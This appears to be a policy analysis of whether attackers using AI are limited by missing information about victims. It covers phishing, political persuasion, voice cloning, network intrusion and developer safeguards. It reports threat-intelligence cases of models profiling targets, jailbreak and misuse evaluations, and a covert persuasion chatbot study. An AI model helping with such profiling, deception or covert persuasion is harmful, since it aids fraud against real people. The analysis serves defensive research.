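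| APT42, Iran | Official email addresses, and business partners who could make a pretext credible | Use of a target's biography to design a persona that the target might respond to | Google |
| UNC2970, North Korea | Defence and cybersecurity companies, technical job roles and salaries | Research that suits the group's habit of posing as corporate recruiters | Google |
| GTG-20006, Russia | Public information for lists of phishing targets | Theft of email from at least eight organisations | Anthropic |
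| GTG-30004, Iran | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Profiles that added detail to an existing list of targets | Anthropic |

UNC6418 shows the most direct link between research and attack, because Google saw the group send phishing to every account it had looked for. GTG-20006 also used its research, but its success may owe more to its technical tools than to what it knew about the recipients. None of these cases shows how many people would have fallen for the same attacks if the attackers had known less about them, so unlike an experiment, they don't measure how much that knowledge helped.

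Attackers consider research worth doing. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers, like ordinary users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting. Some asked for detailed hierarchies of the finance, security and human resources departments at large companies, and for those companies' relationships with outside firms. At the museum, the equivalent facts would be that Dana reports to Ruth and that a contractor is moving the collection. One attacker tried to identify the exact computer a particular person used, and asked the model for photos of that person using it.

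SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarises a later report, from September. The report describes a group called Basin Castle using language models to profile high-value targets, and one called Calanque Ion using them to find email addresses. According to a list Google published, these are new names for TEMP.Hex and APT42, so the report adds evidence about two groups already in the table.

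Some evidence also suggests that this research has limits. In 2025, OpenAI banned users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies and had asked ChatGPT for profiles of particular targets. IT Brew (2025) reports that the models gave them only publicly available information.

Anthropic found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to the attackers, such as which targets to choose and how to make money from what they stole. AI did much of the work in between. Anthropic thinks this makes campaigns cheaper without much changing the potential payoff, so targets that used to be marginal become worth attacking. The same result follows from Herley's condition when the cost of research, *c*, falls. However, Anthropic is describing hacking in general, where AI cuts the cost of building tools and breaking in as well as the cost of research.

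### When AI mainly writes and translates

Scam networks often use AI for writing and translation. OpenAI banned a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that had used its models to create fake personas, write and translate messages to targets, and advertise the network's schemes. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. They wrote some prompts by hand and used an automated chatbot for other conversations.

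A scam like this needs little research, because the same pretext suits a large group of people and those who reply reveal more about themselves as they talk. The scammers may not know enough Indonesian to hold that conversation themselves, so the model probably helps them more than better information about each young man would.

In a Chinese operation described in Anthropic's report, the operator used Claude for both research and translation while trying to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur armed units there. The operator had material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels but knew no Arabic. Claude used the material to write profiles of people, noting who was short of money or separated from family, then drafted messages in the Syrian dialect and translated the replies.

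Although this is recruitment rather than phishing, it closely resembles the hypothetical thief who reads Ruth's mail and writes poor English. The operator already had plenty of information about the target but could make little use of it without a model that could work in the language. The case supports the view that information and capability are complements, and that which one limits an attacker depends on what the attacker already has.

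### What AI companies can and cannot see

Counting the published cases can't show whether attackers use AI more for research or for writing, because the companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says that its report covers the most notable and novel activity it found and that these cases aren't typical misuse.

An AI company also sees only the part of an attack that involves its own products. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Someone who uses one company's model only to translate emails could therefore have researched the recipients with another company's model or an ordinary search engine, or bought a list of them.

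Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in AI companies' records. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it.

The companies probably miss more of attackers' research than of their writing. A request to draft a message from a fake bank looks suspicious by itself, but recruiters, journalists and salespeople also ask who runs a finance department. Google makes this point about UNC2970, whose questions about job roles and salaries could have come from an ordinary professional. If the companies do miss more of the research, the published cases understate how often attackers use AI to gather information.

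The companies differ in how much they can see of what users do after using their models. Google could connect UNC6418's questions to later phishing because it also tracks attacks outside Gemini. Anthropic says it may see the preparation for an influence operation but can't itself follow the operation once it goes live. A company in that position can report that someone collected facts about a person, but has to rely on others to learn whether the facts helped.

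### Where the information comes from

Public staff lists, which appear in the attempts DeepMind's researchers studied, are the simplest source, but attackers can also use less obvious public ones. One Iran-linked user in Anthropic's report compiled a list of American military personnel from the captions of public photographs.

People publish their own employment history on professional networking sites. In June 2026 the domestic security services of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned in a bulletin, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, that Chinese military intelligence officers pose as recruiters or consultants and advertise jobs on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. The officers rank the résumés they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Applicants who pass the first stages write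 a trial report, for example on defence in the Indo-Pacific, and then the supposed client asks for more privileged information. Applicants earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) is about how insiders are recruited and doesn't mention AI or phishing. It is still useful evidence about information, because applicants hand over their own details and the officers use them to choose whom to pursue. According to the bulletin, applicants often have no direct access to secrets, but even a small piece of information can be valuable when combined with others. A thief could learn about the museum in the same way, by advertising a job for bookkeepers and asking applicants how their current employer approves payments.

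Data breaches give attackers facts that people never chose to publish, and once someone makes the records searchable, looking up another victim takes almost no effort. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude in attacks on European political organisations. The hacktivist built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen records, including national health identifiers, and put it on the dark web. Visitors could look up people linked to a political movement by name. Another French-speaking criminal ran a searchable service that included about 400,000 customer records from a telecoms company, with bank details.

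Stolen credentials can give an attacker information from inside an organisation. GTG-20006 exported whole mailboxes from at least two manufacturers of drone components. The group was after drone technology, so the theft shows that attackers can collect internal information in bulk, but not that they use it to write better phishing messages.

Attackers can get information about a victim by breaking into another organisation that holds it. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest internet access for hotels, and combined guest records with data from guests' devices to select people for further attacks. Microsoft's threat researchers reported on the same method in July 2026. So even if the museum protects its systems well, a thief might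 learn about the storage project from the contractor's mailbox or the company that hosts the contractor's invoices.

Attackers can also buy information, and did long before generative AI. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice announced that Epsilon, a large marketing company, would pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge over its sale of consumer data. Employees had sold lists covering more than 30 million people to clients who committed mail fraud, much of it aimed at older people. KBM Group, another data company, agreed to pay $42 million in a similar case later that year.

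The lists were valuable because they identified people who were likely to respond, and the fraudsters could send the same letter to everyone on a list. Ho and colleagues similarly found that attackers used hijacked mailboxes more to choose recipients than to tailor messages. The résumés in the Five Eyes bulletin also serve to rank people. Most of the phishing experiments don't measure this use of information, because the researchers choose the recipients and vary only the email. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much information helps an attacker, even if they correctly measure its effect on each message.

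### Attacks that need little information about the victim

The findings of Ho and colleagues are also the best evidence against the bottleneck argument. The attackers they studied already had access to a work mailbox, yet only 7% of the phishing incidents used content specific to the recipient or organisation. The attackers mostly left available information unused, so they probably weren't short of it.

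But those emails date from 2018, when using the information took far more work than it does with AI. GTG-20006, for example, used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Repeating the study with recent emails could show whether attackers now tailor more of their messages. If they don't, a more likely explanation is that a generic message from a trusted address works well enough.

Other criminals don't choose their victims in advance. According to SecurityWeek's summary of Google's findings, a group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The search revealed who was vulnerable, so nobody had to research the victims beforehand.

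A stolen password is information about a particular victim, but an attacker who has it can get access without deceiving anyone. These attacks are therefore consistent with the claim that phishing works better with more context. However, they count against any broader claim that a lack of knowledge about the victim holds back criminals who use AI, because many of them can choose an attack that doesn't require such knowledge.

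AI may make this kind of attack more common. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". By November 2026, another edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. Such agents could research thousands of people like Dana or search for exposed passwords around the clock. The published cases don't show what either approach costs or earns, so it's unclear which will pay better.

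Crime statistics show the scale of the problem but not whether it depends more on the model or on information about the victim. In the FBI's figures for 2025, business email compromise caused far greater losses than phishing, from far fewer complaints. Knowing the victim's suppliers and managers may make fraud far more lucrative, or the thieves may just target people who can send large payments. The FBI sorts complaints by type of crime, not by what the thief knew. If Dana reported the loss of the $40,000 deposit, her complaint would count as business email compromise whether the thief had read Ruth's mail, bought a list of people who pay invoices, or made a lucky guess.

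## Does the argument hold for misuse other than phishing?

Not knowing enough about the victim limits an attacker only if three conditions hold. The harm must require information about a particular person or organisation, that information must be hard to get, and a better model must be unable to succeed without it. The attempt to steal the museum's deposit through Dana meets these conditions fairly well, because a convincing request mentions "CSM" and the thief can't look that up or guess it. Political persuasion, impersonation, computer intrusion and biological weapons each at least partly fail one or more of the conditions.

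### Political persuasion

A campaign can send every voter the same message without knowing anything about them individually. Many campaigns use personal data anyway, because they expect people to respond better to arguments that suit their age, job or party. This practice is called "microtargeting". Writing a separate message for each voter used to be too much work, but a language model can write each one in seconds.

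*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether tailoring political messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. The study recruited 8,587 people in the United States. Most of them received a message of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, on one of four political issues. Some messages were generic. For others, GPT-4 received between one and nine facts about the reader, such as their age, occupation and party. Another group received messages based on false facts about them.

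The untailored messages shifted opinion by 6.2 percentage points relative to people who read no message, the tailored ones by 4.8 and those tailored to false facts by 3.1. The gap between tailored and untailored messages could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23), but the untailored ones were clearly more persuasive than those based on false facts. Each additional fact used for tailoring added 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On two of the issues, NATO and sanctions against China, tailoring made the messages significantly less persuasive. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of people with the reader's traits.

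A well-known experiment seemed to show that GPT-4 is more persuasive when it has information about the person it is talking to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without the information. The odds were only 22% higher when GPT-4 lacked it too, a difference that could be due to chance.

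The bottleneck argument is best tested by comparing GPT-4 with the personal information to GPT-4 without it. The article originally reported a statistically significant advantage for GPT-4 with the information (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. They now estimate that personal information raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (P = 0.07). The experiment is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

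*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study and gives a more precise estimate. In it, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In one version of the personalised conversations, the model was given the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it. In other versions, the researchers also used facts such as age and party to train the system. The next table compares the gain in persuasion from personal information with the gains from other changes, each as a percentage of the persuasive effect without that change.

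| Change | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using information about the participant | 0.43 | 5% |
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 | 15% |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 | 27% |
| Optimising open-weight models for persuasion | 2.32 | 32% |

Personal information never added more than one point, however the researchers used it. This counts against the moderate version of the bottleneck argument, which ranks context above capability. The model had the participants' own reasons for their views, which few campaigns know, but they helped it less than a one-paragraph instruction did.

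The other gains are less uniform than the table suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers train commercial models in different ways, and that the larger commercial models weren't reliably more persuasive. Optimising for persuasion added only 0.63 points to the effect of commercial models. But it raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, which made that model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

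Facts about the reader probably matter less here than in phishing, where they make a false story believable. Ruth's name works in a phishing email because Dana really does take instructions from Ruth. Knowing that Dana is 46 and rents her flat doesn't make a claim about the minimum wage more credible. At most it helps the writer choose which argument to lead with, and an argument that persuades most people has a good chance of persuading her too.

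#### Results from 2026

Newer experiments also find large effects from factors unrelated to the individual. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from 2025 in surveys of 19,145 people. In the part about immigration, a conversation with a model raised support for the policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The average effects of the four models in that part ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The instruction to provide facts didn't help every model, and it lowered GPT-4.1's average effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

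Models can also be more persuasive than highly skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The model's advantage seems to come from how much it can say about the issue, which is a generic capability.

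Tailoring can also make a model less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' recommendation, using the same arguments for everyone. Explaining those arguments through the participant's work or hobbies made it less persuasive, unless it also adopted a warm tone, and even then it was no more persuasive than a neutral assistant that didn't tailor its explanations. The assistant announced that it was drawing on the person's background, which a covert campaign wouldn't do, and this may have put people off.

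Some kinds of tailoring have worked. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political ads matched to people's personalities were more effective than ads that weren't. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that these ads kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about them. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their result doesn't rule out effective personalisation by other models or methods. So personality may be more useful to know than age or occupation, but it is also harder to find out.

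#### Opinions, actions and opportunities

Most of these experiments measured opinions, whereas phishing depends on getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. For example, telling the model to provide facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The small effect of personal information on opinions might therefore not carry over to actions.

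There is little evidence on whether tailoring a message changes what people do, and it is mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both studies, much like phishing emails with mistaken details.

Information can also help a campaign choose whom to approach. In the petition experiments, the conversations mostly mobilised people who already supported the cause. A campaign that can identify these supporters can concentrate on them without changing its message, just as fraudsters bought lists of people likely to respond to a letter.

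Outside a paid survey, the hardest input to obtain may be a conversation with the target. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 for an experiment with 3,160 participants. Those who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

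Eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that the covert chatbot would shift a hypothetical yes-or-no vote by one percentage point and the open one by 21. The covert chatbot had a capable model and some knowledge of its users, but it seldom had a chance to raise the subject. Even after the researchers added an economics story to the news page and suggested economic topics, 40% of the people in that group never saw it mention basic income.

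### Cloned voices and fabricated images

Impersonation does need information about a particular person, because even a better model can't imitate Ruth's voice without a recording of it. But a recording is often easy to find. Ruth may have given a talk that the museum put online, and a thief could use it to imitate her in a phone call to Dana about the deposit.

Better models also need less material from the victim. In January 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system VALL-E could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample, which is shorter than most voicemail greetings.

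AARP, an American organisation for older people, lists "family in distress" calls among the uses of voice cloning. In these calls, a criminal poses as a relative in trouble. Besides a recording of the relative's voice, the criminal needs the victim's phone number and has to know that the two are related. Some of this may be on a public social media page, but getting a family nickname wrong can make the victim suspicious, just as a phishing email can if it mentions a department Dana has never heard of.

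In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The police said the criminals had used publicly available footage. The criminals also had to pick an employee who could make the transfers and would obey the chief financial officer, so any information that was hard to find was about how the firm was organised.

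Official figures suggest that much AI-assisted fraud requires even less information about the victim. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams involving AI caused $632 million in losses, about 71% of that total. These scams can use a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. Criminals have hours of footage of the celebrity and don't need to know anything about the viewers.

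The FBI thinks its totals may be too low, and the share could also be misleading because victims notice AI more easily in some scams than in others. A fake celebrity video is easy to recognise afterwards, but someone who got a call in a relative's cloned voice may never learn how the caller imitated it.

Fabricating intimate images of someone requires their likeness, since the harm consists in depicting that person, but photographs of the victim are rarely hard to get. In 2024, a court in Spain put 15 schoolchildren on probation for a year for creating and spreading AI-generated nude images of girls at their school. They had copied photographs of the girls' faces from social media profiles. Classmates, colleagues and former partners usually already have such photographs.

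Before generative AI, most abusers lacked the skill or patience to edit a photograph convincingly. Software has largely removed that obstacle. Abusers don't need to know about the victim's life either, because the images can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake.

### Computer intrusion

A flaw in a common operating system or web browser exposes everyone who uses it. An attacker looking for one needs the software, which anyone can download, but no information about Dana or the museum. This part of hacking therefore depends almost entirely on capability.

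Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and considered it so good at finding security flaws that it gave selected organisations early access to secure their software. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which compiles the public evidence. However large the advance was, a model that is better at finding flaws helps an attacker who has no victim in mind. This contradicts the strong version of the bottleneck argument, if that argument is applied to hacking.

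An intruder inside the museum's network needs target-specific context. She has to learn which computers there are, which accounts can reach them and where the museum keeps its payment records. Very little of this is public, but unlike the meaning of "CSM", much of it is visible to an intruder who knows how to look.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

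Both models faced the same simulated company, so the difference in their results comes from capability. The better model could find and use more of the information it needed. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

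Information was easier to get in the simulations than it would be in a real organisation. According to The Decoder, the simulations had no active defenders or security tools, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. An intruder exploring a monitored network risks discovery with every search, so knowing the layout beforehand would help more there. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had gained access to the network.

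One way to gain access is to trick an employee, such as Dana, into giving up a password, and the attacker may need to know something about the employee to do that. Another is to exploit a flaw in software that the museum's network exposes to the internet, which requires no knowledge of the staff. As models get better at exploiting flaws, attackers may have less reason to research people.

### Biological weapons

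Someone who wants to spread a disease doesn't need to know who will catch it. The bottleneck argument concerns information about a victim, so it doesn't apply here, though it might apply to an attempt to poison one particular person.

Experts instead debate which other input is scarce. Some argue that much of the necessary knowledge is already public, and that a lack of practical laboratory skill, equipment or materials stops most people. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point when they remark that a toxin design is useless without the ingredients. Others worry that models can increasingly explain failed experiments and guide people through work that used to require an experienced colleague, which would make skill less scarce too. Both sides are arguing about generic capability and physical resources, so evidence that phishing works better when it names a colleague of the victim has no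 bearing on who is right.

The table applies the three conditions to all four kinds of misuse.

| Misuse | Does it need information about a particular victim? | Is that information hard to get? | Can a better model do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | No, though information can help to choose whom to approach | Age and party are often easy to find, personality and personal reasons less so | Largely yes for changing opinions, but few experiments have measured actions |
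| Cloned voices and fabricated images | Yes, at least a recording or photograph of the person imitated | Usually not, although family or workplace details may be | No, but it can work with a shorter recording |
| Computer intrusion | Not for finding flaws in common software, but yes for acting inside a network | Often hard from outside and easier from inside | It still needs the information, but can gather much of it in a weakly defended network |
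| Biological weapons | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

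## What can AI developers detect and refuse?

To stop an attack on Dana before it reaches her, an AI developer has to recognise it from what the attacker asks a model to do. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay on the site Normal Tech, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is usually impossible for phishing, because the email itself is ordinary. It might mention a deadline on the recipient's current project and ask her to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't show the model. They conclude that developers could make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

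The payment request under Ruth's name fits this description. The thief can add the fraudulent account number himself, so his prompt to the model may be word for word the same as one Ruth would write.

Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about disinformation. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories, then add the misleading framing themselves. They therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use a model's output, such as email filters for phishing. They accept a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user plans to do with it. They also still see some value in training models to refuse.

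### Two kinds of missing information

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument sounds like the bottleneck argument, but it concerns the model's lack of information about its user rather than the attacker's lack of information about the victim.

The bottleneck argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can each be true without the other. A thief who has read all of Ruth's mail knows plenty about Dana, so the bottleneck argument doesn't apply to him, but a model still can't distinguish him from Ruth. If a developer could verify what every user intended, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would fail, but a thief who wrote his emails by hand would still not know what "CSM" means.

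### One reminder or 500 profiles

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that ruling out either kind entirely is unhelpful. Two hypothetical requests show where each side is right.

Suppose a user asks for an email reminding Dana to pay the storage deposit by Friday, and one in 10,000 such requests comes from a fraudster. Refusing them all would block 9,999 honest emails for every dishonest one. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that, in this case, nothing in the text would help the model identify the dishonest request.

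Another user uploads the names of 500 employees at several companies. He asks for each person's manager and current project, then for an email to each employee in their manager's name. Suppose fraudsters are 1,000 times as likely as honest users to ask for this. The odds that he is a fraudster rise from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, or about one chance in 11. Suppose he also paid with a stolen card, and that this is 20 times as common among fraudsters. If the two clues are independent, the chance rises to two in three.

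If the chance of misuse is one in 11, refusing outright would usually be a mistake, but the developer could reasonably ask the user for an explanation or have an employee review the account. If the chance is two in three, suspending the account might be justified. So Cullen is right about this request, although the model could judge only part of the evidence by itself, and the rest comes from the account.

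The provider can detect the misuse from the 500 names. To get a tailored email, an attacker has to supply facts about the target or have the model find them, and either way the provider receives a record of who the target is. If information and capability are complements, the facts that make an attack more effective also make it easier to detect. The Braunschweig researchers personalised more than 3,000 emails. If they had used a commercial service, its provider would have received a profile of a named person for each one.

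This helps least against the most expensive frauds. An attacker interested only in Dana needs one profile, and a single profile doesn't stand out. An attacker can also have the model write a generic email and add the personal details with ordinary software, as the security team did in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues. That works for names and job titles, but building a whole story around each recipient this way is harder.

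### Refusal

A model can refuse when a user states a harmful purpose or the request reveals one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, forbids generating content for scams, phishing or social engineering. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

Refusals can obstruct security training, because companies need realistic emails for the simulated phishing they send their staff. Anthropic's policy permits authorised testing in its section on access to computer systems, but it bans phishing content in another section that doesn't repeat the exception. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its rules, case by case.

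*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much help 14 models give fraudsters in practice, using scenarios that cover romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, developed the scenarios with law enforcement and policy experts.

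Each test was a conversation with 12 fixed requests, two for each of six stages: planning, gathering intelligence, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. The supposed user was a criminal without technical skills, a criminal with technical skills or an organised group. In one version of each conversation the user stated a criminal purpose, and in another the purpose sounded legitimate.

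GPT-4.1 rated the responses from 1 to 6 on how ready they were to use in a crime and, separately, on how much they added to what a web search would provide. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's o4-mini and several from Mistral, all older than today's best. Two were open-weight models that someone had trained further to remove their safeguards.

Across 20,088 evaluations of 14 models, 88.5% of responses were refusals or contained only generic information, and 5.6% contained material ready for immediate use. For the two models without safeguards, 22.5% of responses contained such material. The overall figure includes those two models, so the rate for the other 12 must be below 5.6%.

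The choice of model affected the usability of the responses more than anything else the researchers varied. When the purpose sounded legitimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted usability score, at 1.45, and a version of Llama 3.1 without safeguards had the highest, at 3.26. That Llama model has only 8 billion parameters, and larger and newer models didn't clearly tend to score higher, so training to refuse probably mattered more than capability.

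The average usability score was 0.86 points higher when the purpose sounded legitimate than when it was openly criminal. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a model can't check what users say about themselves. The differences between the crimes also fit their argument. When the purpose was openly criminal, the average score was 1.17 for identity theft, where the requests were more technical, and 1.62 for impersonating an executive, the scenario closest to the attack on Dana. Mai and colleagues suggest that the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear in social engineering.

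But models can sometimes infer a user's purpose from the conversation. One model refused to answer a question about gathering intelligence because the series of requests "strongly indicates malicious intent rather than legitimate security testing". In another run, it answered the same question with technical details.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave fraudsters little useful information without extensive effort to get around the safeguards. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which AI-written emails did as well as those by human experts. Mai and colleagues graded the responses but didn't try them on potential victims, so their scores don't predict how many people would be deceived. They also relied on experts to judge what a web search would find, rather than having anyone attempt the same tasks with a search engine.

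Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and found that the safeguards were inconsistent across models and requests. They then sent between one and three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked on a link.

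Those 12 clicks came from 268 emails, a click rate of 4.5%, which is close to the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig. The one email printed in full in the paper offers free coffee at a charity event and contains nothing about the recipient except a name. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. None received a human-written email for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the AI contributed to the 11%.

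Emails like the one about coffee need no research on the recipient, so limits on looking people up would not prevent them. If the model doesn't refuse to write them, the provider might still detect the misuse, but only from other information about the account.

### Limits on looking people up

Providers can also restrict requests for information about individuals. This could expose an attack while the attacker is still researching the victim, even if they plan to write the deceptive messages elsewhere.

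But many honest users look people up too. The museum's fundraiser might research 500 possible donors and write a personal letter to each. The main visible difference from the request about 500 employees is that the fundraiser signs her own name.

Current policies draw the line in different places:

| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general policy | Compiling dossiers on people, or identifying them from anonymous activity, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them | Research for other purposes, which the provider has to distinguish from harmful research |
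| Anthropic's rules for AI agents | Profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, and mass surveillance across websites in order to send messages | How much research counts as mass surveillance |
| OpenAI's general policy | Profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation | Information that is neither private nor sensitive |

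Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* sets out rules for agents that apply whatever the user's purpose. This makes them easier to enforce than the general policy, but they might also stop a fundraiser from finding out which donors had recently retired.

OpenAI's rule on profiling does little to protect information that is already public. Ruth's name and Dana's job title are on the museum's staff page, so they are hardly private. The ban on fraud still covers a thief who looks them up, but OpenAI would have to know that he is a thief to enforce it.

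An attacker who can't use a model for research can still use a search engine, and the Braunschweig figures suggest that manual research can be profitable when the expert doing it earns a low wage. Limits on using models to look people up would therefore do more to deter attackers who have to pay high wages and those who want to write to thousands of people quickly.

### Monitoring across an account

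A provider can look for patterns in everything an account has done. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can judge hundreds of requests together instead of one at a time. If an attack follows, it is further evidence of what the user intended.

A pattern of misuse can include requests that would mean little separately. According to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI reported that a small set of accounts, probably from China, asked for information about people in the United States, online forums and the locations of federal buildings, and for guidance on face-swapping software. A journalist or a film student might have an innocent reason to make any one of these requests.

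Monitoring obstructs legitimate work less directly than refusal does, because it doesn't have to interrupt anyone. Its main drawback is the loss of privacy. An employee who reviews a suspicious account may read confidential business correspondence or a journalist's notes on a source. Monitoring may also come too late, because it can take many requests to establish a pattern, and the attacker may already have sent the emails.

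Anthropic says it may warn users it suspects of violations, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Its policy also forbids using several accounts to avoid detection, or a different account to get around a ban. OpenAI says it monitors use with privacy safeguards and that users can appeal.

It is hard to say how well developers detect and refuse misuse. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little information to judge this. Developers have since described many cases, but only of misuse they noticed. Heiding and Lermen describe these voluntary efforts as inconsistent across providers. They suggest that governments consider making them mandatory, and that AI companies might be liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards.

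### Identity checks

An identity check can establish who a user is and whether the provider has banned that person before. This makes it harder for an attacker to spread 500 profiles over dozens of accounts, and easier for the police to trace him. But the check reveals little about the user's purpose. It might show that someone who wants an email signed by Ruth is not Ruth, but that person could be an office assistant writing for Ruth with her permission.

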